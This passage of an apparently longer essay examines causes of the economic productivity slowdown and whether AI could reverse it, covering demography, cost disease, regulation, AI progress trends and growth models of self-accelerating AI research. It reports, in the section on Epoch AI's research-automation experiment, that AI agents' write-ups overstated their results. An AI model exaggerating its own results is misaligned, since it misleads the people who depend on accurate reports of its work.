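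Among the causes of the slowdown, AI could most directly relieve a shortage of researchers. If software can do their work, research effort no longer depends on how many children people have or how long they study. On Jones's assumptions, ten times as much research effort would eventually make income per person a little more than twice as high, and further growth would require still more effort. He also notes that computers, DNA sequencers and the internet have already automated parts of research and American growth has not risen, though it might have been lower without them.

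### Fewer workers per person

In *Fully Grown* (2021), Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, argues that slow growth is mostly a result of economic success. Growth in American output per person fell from 2.25 percent a year in 1950–2000 to 1.00 percent in 2000–2016. He attributes 0.80 percentage points of the drop to smaller families and ageing, 0.20 to the shift from goods to services, 0.15 to less movement of workers and business between firms, and 0.10 to people moving house less often.

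The largest item reflects the baby boom. As the boomers and growing numbers of women took jobs, the share of Americans working rose and added 0.45 percentage points a year to growth. After 2000 the share fell and subtracted 0.35 points a year, a swing of 0.80 points. Vollrath calls this decline a success because people chose smaller families as living standards rose, contraception improved and women gained careers. Inside Story objects that workforce participation also fell by more than four percentage points among Americans aged 15 to 64, which is harder to call a success.

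A more serious limitation is that retirement lowers output per person but not necessarily output per hour. In *Productivity slowdown*, Boppart and Li (2021) find that growth in output per hour fell by 1.9 percentage points between 1996–2004 and 2005–2019. They attribute 71 percent of that drop to TFP and none of it to changes in workforce quality.

The choice of years explains some of the disagreement. Boppart and Li start from a boom, while Vollrath's first period combines the fast 1950s and 1960s with the slow 1970s and 1980s. In his figures, productivity growth falls only from 1.51 to 1.26 percent. Manhattan Institute's *‘Fully Grown’ Review* likewise finds that output per worker grew almost as fast after 2000 as it had between 1970 and 2000. Demography therefore explains much of the slower growth in income since 2000, but it can't explain why productivity growth fell after the boom. Clancy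 points out in *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown* that Vollrath's book isn't about the change around 1970.

Demography may have contributed to that change in another way. Vandenbroucke (2018), in *The Baby Boomers and the Productivity Slowdown*, argues that young workers have little capital and few skills, so their large influx in the 1970s slowed the growth of capital and skills per worker. Gordon's TFP figures adjust for capital and education, so this influx could explain the fall in TFP growth only to the extent that inexperience made workers less productive.

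AI could ease the shortage of workers in an ageing population by doing some of the work, though it would not reverse the ageing itself. Output per person could then rise even while the share of people with jobs fell.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that productivity grows more slowly in services than in goods. Vollrath gives an example in an article for the London School of Economics. A manufacturer can halve the labour that goes into a laptop without the buyer noticing, but a restaurant that halves its staff gives worse service.

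Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each of whom can produce one unit of goods or one unit of services a year. People want equal amounts of both, so 50 workers produce each. Productivity in goods then grows by 3 percent a year, doubling about every 23 years, while productivity in services stays the same.

After the first doubling, the 50 goods workers could make 100 units, but people want an equal amount of services. About 17 of the workers therefore move into services, and the economy produces 67 units of each.

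| Goods per worker | Workers in goods | Workers in services | Units of each produced | Growth since previous row, percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | – |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 11 | 89 | 89 | 0.45 |

Technology in each industry improves as steadily as before, yet the economy's growth falls by almost two thirds. Services also become more expensive relative to goods, because restaurants have to match factory wages but a meal takes as much labour as ever. This rise in relative cost is the "disease", although people in the example consume more of everything.

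The example exaggerates the effect, because real customers buy relatively more of what becomes cheaper. Vollrath's estimate of 0.20 points is less than a sixth of the slowdown he wants to explain. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2012) calculate that American productivity would have grown 0.2 to 0.3 points a year faster between 1947 and 2010 without the shift between industries. That is an average for the whole period, and the shift could have caused a slowdown only if its drag on growth increased over time. Goldin and colleagues find that changing industry shares explain very little of the slowdown since 2005, except in Germany.

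The mechanism may matter more for AI than it did for the past slowdown. In the last row of the table, even if goods required no labour, output would rise by only 12.5 percent, from 89 units to 100. If AI improved only the industries that were already improving quickly, it would have little effect on the whole economy. This is the problem of weak links in growth models.

But AI could also improve services themselves. Someone who wants a tax return or a translation may not mind whether a person produced it. Clancy points out that childcare workers, doctors and waiters partly sell their attention, and they can't provide more than an hour of it per hour worked. AI could therefore relieve the cost disease in services like tax preparation and translation, but not in services where customers are paying for a person's attention. Syverson (2026) notes that workers whom AI displaces may move into slow-growing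 industries, as earlier generations moved from farms to factories and then to services.

### Regulation and fear of risk

Thiel blames a change in culture as well as the rules. In *If progress has stalled, we need to know why*, Crawford quotes his view that something has made people "less ambitious, more risk-averse". Cautious voters demand stricter rules, which then discourage people from trying anything new.

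The best evidence that regulation contributed to the slowdown comes from particular industries, above all from land-use rules in construction and changing safety requirements in American nuclear power. Both tightened at about the time growth slowed. The direct effect on the whole economy looks smaller. Construction's weak productivity reduced American economic growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year. If regulation caused a third of that, it contributed less than 0.1 points, compared with the 1.2-point fall in the growth of output per hour that Gordon reports. This rough figure omits indirect effects, such as expensive housing that keeps workers out of productive cities.

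Vollrath attributes none of the slowdown since 2000 to regulation. He reports in his LSE article that, if anything, more heavily regulated states and industries grew faster. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a comparison of existing industries misses technologies that regulation kept off the market. Growing industries may also attract more regulation. The cultural part of Thiel's explanation is even harder to test, because progress may itself make people more cautious by giving them more to lose.

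AI would barely affect this cause. It could prepare a permit application in minutes, but it could also write the neighbours' objections just as fast, and officials would still have to decide. Rules can change, as the American reversal on supersonic flight shows, but only if politicians act.

### Fewer new firms and job changes

Productivity also grows when better firms replace worse ones and workers move to more productive employers. Economists call this turnover business dynamism, and it has declined in the United States and several other countries. Goldin and colleagues review evidence that differences in American firms' productivity gains grew, but firms hired and shed workers less in response. This contradicts one benign explanation of the decline, that firms have become more alike and workers therefore have less to gain by moving.

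In 24 rich countries, the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry also increased their productivity lead over the rest between 2001 and 2014. Other firms caught up more slowly than before, perhaps because competition had weakened.

Goldin and co-authors estimate that resources moved to their best uses more slowly after 2005, and that this explains about 0.38 percentage points of the 1.61-point fall in the growth of American output per hour. The estimate ranges from 0.06 to 0.66 points, depending on how economists measure the gap between firms' prices and costs. Declining dynamism may also be a symptom of other changes, since a shortage of good ideas would give people fewer reasons to start a company, and slower population growth would mean fewer founders and customers.

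A recent revival in productivity growth suggests the decline isn't permanent. Syverson finds that American output per hour has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5 percent in the 2010s. The acceleration began when spending on AI was still small, soon after a surge in new businesses and job changes during the pandemic, so AI is unlikely to have been the only initial cause. Syverson thinks it may be contributing now.

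AI could raise or lower business dynamism. It might let a few people start a company that once needed fifty, or it might favour large firms that own the most data and computing power.

### What AI could change

| Cause | Slowdown it fits best | What capable AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Great inventions used up | 1970s | Relieve it partly, by finding what remains |
| Limits on schooling and the number of researchers | After 2000 | Relieve it, if AI can do research |
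| Fewer workers per person | After 2000, in income per person | Sidestep it, by doing their work |
| Shift to services | Small effect in both periods | Relieve it where people want a result and leave it where they want a person |
| Regulation and fear of risk | 1970s, mainly in building and energy | Leave it almost unchanged without political action |
| Fewer new firms and job changes | After 2000 | Strengthen or weaken it |

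These causes are compatible, and several reinforce one another, so their effects can't simply be added up. For example, ageing may reduce the number of new firms, and building restrictions make it more expensive to move to a better job. Goldin and colleagues conclude that no single cause explains the slowdown since 2005. Their estimates for the United States also attribute a large part of the slowdown to slower growth in capital per worker, and smaller parts to measurement error and the slowdown in world trade.

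The sceptical argument about AI is weakest where progress depended on the number of researchers and strongest where people already had usable ideas but couldn't apply them. If the main constraint was a shortage of researchers, better drugs and building methods should reach customers faster as AI improves. If it was rules and slow-moving firms, promising designs will accumulate while the number of finished products hardly changes.

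## Whether AI's own progress can be extrapolated

AI can make up for a shortage of researchers only if it keeps improving. The records of aircraft, house building and TFP are little direct evidence of whether it will, because computing advanced quickly over the same decades. But physical technologies illustrate two ways a long trend can end. Airliners met a physical obstacle near the speed of sound, while American reactor building declined as costs rose and utilities stopped placing orders. AI could likewise reach a technical limit or run short of the money and electricity it needs to keep improving.

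### Kurzweil's law and the S-curve

Kurzweil argued for extrapolation in a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, on the grounds that each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, so progress speeds up. He estimated that the pace was doubling every decade, which meant the 21st century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

The usual objection to extrapolating progress is that technologies follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as they approach a limit, as airliner speeds did. Kurzweil agrees that any single technology follows such a curve, but he expects a new technology to take over before progress stalls. His main example is calculating machines, which moved from electromechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits while the cost of a calculation kept falling.

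This describes computing well, but it fails as a law of technology in general. If the overall pace of progress had doubled every decade, progress would have been 32 times as fast in 2020 as in 1970, and the records of productivity, life expectancy and transport show nothing like that. Successor technologies arrived in computing but not in passenger aviation, and the law can't be used to predict whether they will arrive in AI.

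AI has already been through one such handover. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it practises tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Judged by pretraining alone, progress would have seemed to be levelling off, but reinforcement learning kept the models improving. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text but had capability scores of 127 and 149.

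### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve. For a quantity that starts at 1, doubles every year at first and can never exceed a ceiling K, the formula is

y(t) = K × 2^t / (K − 1 + 2^t)

When 2^t is much smaller than K, the denominator is close to K, so the formula gives almost exactly 2^t, which is ordinary exponential growth. When 2^t is much larger than K, the result is close to K.

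| Years | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 114 | 128 | 128 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,728 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 999 | 511,856 | 1,048,576 |

After five years the three curves differ by only 3 percent, which ordinary measurement error would hide. A logistic curve's percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so at 3 percent of the ceiling the rate is only 3 percent lower than at the start. The data therefore contain almost no information about the ceiling until the curve has risen a substantial part of the way to it.

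Optimists therefore can't treat a smooth exponential record as evidence that no limit exists. Sceptics are right that every exponential must end, but they can't tell from that whether this one will end in two years or twenty. Demographers had the same problem when they announced ceilings on life expectancy.

The scale used to measure AI progress is also in doubt. A score on a benchmark, or standard test, can't exceed 100 percent, so scores on any one test level off even if ability keeps rising. Epoch AI gets around this by combining many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, but nobody knows whether a 20-point gain represents as much improvement at one end of the index as at the other. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that abilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

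Epoch AI fitted curves to four measures of AI progress. Three showed an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and the fourth did not. Several curves fitted each of the three about equally well, so the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate. A five-year forecast from such data depends heavily on which curve the forecaster picks.

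### How long the inputs can keep growing

AI's steady trends have relied on rapidly growing inputs, much as Moore's law relied on ever more research. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grew about 3.5-fold a year. Spending grew about 2.6-fold a year, and each dollar bought about 1.35 times as much computing as the year before. At that pace, computing power would grow about 525-fold in five years. If spending stopped growing and only the chips improved, it would grow only about 4.5-fold.

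Spending on computing has not slowed yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that it is growing 3-fold a year at OpenAI and 4-fold at Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. At 4-fold growth, it would be spending about $2.6 trillion a year by late 2029, or about 8 percent of today's American GDP, and four times that a year later. This pace can't last much beyond three years unless AI makes the economy far larger.

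The wider industry has less room to keep increasing its spending. According to Tom's Hardware, the four largest cloud computing companies were on course to spend more than $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. That is about 2 percent of American GDP, and if it tripled twice more, it would approach a fifth of GDP.

Customers pay for a growing part of this spending. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 with available figures. This growth makes the spending easier to finance, but revenue can't outgrow the economy for long either.

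Stagnation in the physical world affects AI most directly through electricity. Data centres used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, and a US government laboratory expects them to use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. Supplying that much requires new buildings, power stations and transmission lines, and the United States has become slow at construction. Better hardware eases the constraint somewhat. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips are also better at moving data.

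Slower growth in inputs would slow AI's progress but not stop it, because developers would still find better methods. How much progress would slow depends on whether those methods are becoming harder to find.

### The falling price of a given score

One measure of better methods is the cost of getting the same performance. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

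The price of any given level of performance falls more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. That looks like diminishing returns, although Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may instead be charging a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found declines of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found a decline of only about 3-fold a year on a mathematics competition.

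AI has become cheaper faster than any technology Roodman and Bye compared it with. This falling price shows that people are getting better at reproducing what the best models could already do. It doesn't show how much the best models are improving or how much research the savings required. Testing for diminishing returns requires comparing progress with research effort, as Bloom and colleagues did for chips.

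### Faster progress at Anthropic

The closest thing to such a comparison comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Progress in that earlier period was already fast, as Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as quickly in April 2024.

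Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration.

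Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published figures are better evidence for some acceleration than for a doubling.

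In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, considers what a doubling would require. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If each used to contribute half, and computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to be twice as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that progress takes nine times as much labour.

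Cotra estimates that this first step requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the required labour keeps rising, and Cotra roughly estimates that it is now ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about twelve times as productive.

If these numbers are even roughly right, ten times the research labour has produced twice the progress, a steeply diminishing return. The low-hanging-fruit argument would then be correct about AI research but still a poor guide to its speed, because AI can multiply research labour in a way that hiring never could. Cotra also notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, within a year. That extrapolation relies on about one year of data, and nobody knows at what level progress would stop.

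### OpenAI's record of pretraining

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). The measure, log-perplexity, falls as predictions get better. Cotra and Denain analysed the figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Log-perplexity fell at a rate of about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Established scaling laws, which relate how well a model predicts text to the computing power used to train it, would have suggested a slowdown.

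A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In a LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slow and fast periods should be averaged together. Over the four years, log-perplexity fell by roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate and a third of the later one. A few more models should show which explanation is right, because catching up would not sustain the faster rate.

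The measure has its own problems. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) publishes Anthropic's own record in reply, and points out that pretraining loss leaves out everything models learn from reinforcement learning. Broader capability indexes do not show the same break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

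### Evidence against a speed-up

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

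The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic the next month. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. An index is better evidence of pace than an interview, but the two statements could both be true. If each improvement takes more work than the last, a laboratory may need growing help from AI just to stay on its old trend.

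Epoch AI tested the hardest part of AI research, inventing something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to match a training method that people had recently published and the agents had never seen. In this method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents could run their own experiments, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best attempt achieved only 15 percent of the human method's gain. The agents' write-ups also overstated the results.

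This is one test of one invention, and it sets a high standard because Epoch AI chose a human method that had already succeeded. Many human researchers given the same brief would also fail to match it. The result is also compatible with METR's, since AI can speed up a laboratory a great deal by writing code and running experiments while people still supply most of the new ideas.

### Proofs that a computer can check

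In mathematics, AI has already found ideas that people had long failed to find. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, when Claude got far ahead of him. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

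A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to set n true-or-false variables so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves up to three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that the exponent must grow in proportion to n for any method, but OpenAI's AI found a method whose exponent grows more slowly. An internal Claude model had also found such an algorithm, independently and without human input.

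These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI can make only the easy discoveries that people overlooked. Mathematicians had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. The exponential time hypothesis is a little different, because most computer scientists believed it and had little reason to look for a faster method. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) notes that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so people could evidently understand the idea once they knew it existed. Some fields may have more discoveries within reach than their slow progress suggests.

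However, mathematics suits AI unusually well. A model can attempt a proof, have a computer find the faulty step, and try again without risk to anyone. If each check takes an hour, one computer can run almost 9,000 a year. The same checks provide an endless supply of exercises for reinforcement learning. Everything a proof needs follows from the axioms, so more thinking can in principle always substitute for more data.

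A drug designer has none of these advantages. Researchers can't deduce from existing data whether a molecule will damage the liver after two years of use, so they have to give it to patients and wait. Better reasoning could help them choose which molecules to test and reduce failed trials, but the test would still take two years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* accordingly expects the physical parts of scientific research to advance less than the digital parts by 2030, though it also expects strong incentives to speed up the physical ones.

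AI research lies between these extremes. Its experiments run on computers, so they are much faster than clinical trials, but they cost money and give noisy results. That may help explain why some models contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same autumn that others failed to reinvent a training method.

### Capability and its economic effects

Forecasting test scores correctly is not enough to forecast economic output. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. A model that gets most of a task right may save little time if a person has to check all of it, and a small further improvement could then save a great deal. Economic effects may therefore lag behind the index for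 years and then jump.

Prices don't translate simply into benefits either. If revenue rises 8-fold in a year while the price of a given score falls 13-fold, dividing spending by that price implies customers bought about 100 times as much AI, but few people would say they benefited 100 times as much. Their gain depends on which tasks they used it for and whether something else was holding up the work.

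The two forecasts are still connected, because AI companies can keep multiplying their spending on computing only if customers or investors keep paying for it, and investors expect customers to pay eventually. If businesses are slow to find profitable uses for AI, revenue will fall short of investors' expectations, spending on computing will grow more slowly, and the capabilities that depend on it will improve more slowly too.

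## What growth models predict if AI does the research

In the growth models described so far, research effort cannot outgrow the population forever. If AI can do the research, each advance in AI also adds researchers. Small differences in the assumptions then determine whether growth fades or explodes.

### How research can speed itself up

The idea production function, g = θ × S^λ × A^(−β), relates the growth rate of technology to research effort S and the level already reached, A. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and A measures how efficient their software is. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Effective research effort is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

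g = θ × A^(λ−β)

Better software now adds researchers, which raises growth by an amount that depends on λ, but it also uses up the easier improvements, which lowers growth by an amount that depends on β. Growth accelerates without outside help if λ is larger than β, fades if λ is smaller, and is steady and exponential only if the two are equal.

The table starts each case at 10 percent a year, with λ equal to 1.

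| Years | Level and growth, β = 0.5 | Level and growth, β = 1 | Level and growth, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0, 10% | 1.0, 10% | 1.0, 10% |
| 5 | 1.8, 13% | 1.6, 10% | 1.6, 8% |
| 10 | 4.0, 20% | 2.7, 10% | 2.3, 6.7% |
| 15 | 16, 40% | 4.5, 10% | 3.1, 5.7% |
| 18 | 100, 100% | 6.0, 10% | 3.6, 5.3% |
| 20 | infinite | 7.4, 10% | 4.0, 5.0% |

With β at 0.5, the level of technology becomes infinite after 1 / (0.5 × 0.10) = 20 years. Nothing real can become infinite, so something outside the equation has to stop the acceleration. With β at 1.5, technology still quadruples in 20 years. As with S-curves, it is hard to tell from the early years which case applies.

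Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, introduced much of this reasoning to the economics of AI. They treat AI as the latest stage of automation, after looms, steam engines and computers. In their models, AI helps produce both goods and ideas, and fully automating both can cause a growth explosion. But they warn that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", an idea they take from Baumol's cost disease.

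### Estimates for software and for the whole economy

Economists can estimate the ratio of λ to β, called the return to research, without knowing either number. When growth is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the simple model, progress speeds itself up if the ratio is above 1.

The estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply a return of about 0.3 for the whole American economy and about 5 for computer chips. The return for AI software is probably between the two. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put it at about 1, which is at the boundary, based on their estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year while research effort triples.

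Both figures are uncertain. The table uses other estimates of software progress that Cunningham and co-authors collected and keeps their assumption that research effort triples.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Implied return to research |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models, pretraining only) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (largest models, pretraining only) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining only) | 1.0 |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 |

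Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts the return on research effort above 1. If so, the first AI systems that can fully automate AI research might produce far better ones within months, even without more chips.

That conclusion also assumes that research needs no computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. If researchers and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, doubling the number of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips raises research effort by only 41 percent. The return then has to exceed 2 for progress to speed itself up, and only the highest of the four estimates in the table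 does. A study of how well extra researchers can substitute for experiments was inconclusive.

For two further reasons, past returns might not continue if the stock of chips stayed fixed. First, some improvements in training methods help mainly in very large models, so developers might have gained much less from them if computing power had not also grown. Second, extra researchers may get in each other's way. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that limits on how much research can be done in parallel could delay an explosion that the simple model predicts.

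Today's AI does only part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the existing feedback is strong enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. In their calibration, a 1 percent improvement in training efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 0.065 points. With a return of 1, progress sustains its acceleration only if those 0.065 points add more than 1 percent to research effort, or about 15 percent per full point.

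The best evidence suggests the actual figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from 2026, scores 16 points above one that Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was unclear and possibly zero. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. The researchers consider even the fourfold figure too high because it comes from the engineers' own impressions.

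They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-accelerating, though the feedback is getting stronger. The conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. If that return were 2.1, the highest value in the table, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, and 9 percent would exceed it. The more recent twelvefold estimate from Anthropic's staff doesn't show that AI has crossed the threshold, because newer models also score higher.

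Even if acceleration began, it could be brief. AI may be much better at improving some parts of software than others, and some improvements have a ceiling. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, however many AI researchers work on it. Cunningham and co-authors call such a brief acceleration a "growth spurt". They also think AI progress could accelerate in tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics, well before it does in the messier work that makes up most of the economy.

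### When machines can build more machines

A growing economy can spend part of its output on more machines, but the simple model holds the stock of machines fixed. A return of 0.3 may therefore not rule out explosive growth in the whole economy, as it seems to in that model.

If machines do all the work, including research and making more machines, then doubling their number doubles output at any given level of technology. It also doubles research effort, which at a return of 0.3 eventually improves technology by 23 percent (2^0.3 is 1.23). Output therefore rises 2.46-fold, so each machine produces more than before and the next doubling takes less time. Growth accelerates even though ideas keep getting harder to find at the historical rate.

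Davidson (2021) uses similar reasoning in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* to explain why growth sped up over the last 10,000 years. For most of that time, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output further. Then people in richer countries began having fewer children, so higher output no longer increased the number of workers. For about 150 years, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly constant rate. AI could restore this feedback, because companies can use extra output to buy more AI workers.

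The world economy has grown about 3 percent a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Davidson defines explosive growth as 30 percent a year, which would double the economy every two to three years. The argument explains how such growth could happen, but the long record is weak evidence that it will, because estimates of output thousands of years ago are very rough. Machines would also have to replace nearly everything people do in production.

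In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They find that none of these rules out explosive growth and consider it plausible, but they say high confidence is unwarranted, partly because land, energy and capital may be hard to increase quickly.

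In the models Trammell and Korinek survey, machines that can do all the work of production raise growth dramatically even without automated research, contrary to much of the public debate. Automated research speeds up the change but may not cause it alone. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* makes a similar comparison within the AI industry. Its odds, which are judgements rather than measurements, are roughly even that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for making more chips.

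*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such feedback loops in one model. Progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. Bottlenecks do not prevent this outcome if automation spreads fast enough. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a less extreme result from Korinek and Suh, who find growth of about 18 percent a year if AI automates all work within 20 years.

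### How weak links limit the gains

Most economists expect much less, mainly because they doubt that abundance in some tasks can make up for scarcity in others. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and a task that nobody can speed up or replace becomes a weak link that limits total output.

The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 0.5. If tasks that account for a share s of spending become m times as productive, and the inputs to all other tasks stay the same, output is multiplied by

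1 / (1 − s + s/m)

This works like a ten-hour job in which a machine speeds up three of the hours. With s at 0.3, doubling productivity in those tasks raises output by 18 percent, and a tenfold improvement raises it by 37 percent. Infinite productivity would cut the job to seven hours, which raises output by 43 percent (10/7 is about 1.43). Most of the possible gain therefore comes from the first tenfold improvement.

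For infinite productivity and other values of σ, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the general formula (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2 percent of spending | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 30 percent of spending | 1.17 | 1.43 | 2.9 |
| Cognitive work, a third of spending | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
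| 95 percent of spending | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. At that value, AI that was infinitely productive at all cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5 and note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. The choice hardly affects the predicted gain from automating software, but it affects the prediction greatly once AI can do most tasks.

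The result also depends on other inputs staying the same. If AI took over tasks that account for 30 percent of spending, the people who used to do them could move to the remaining tasks. Suppose labour is the only input and those people do their new jobs as well as everyone else. The remaining tasks then get 43 percent more labour, and output rises by 104 percent instead of 43 percent. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes years, so the smaller figure is a better guide to the short run and the larger one to the long run.

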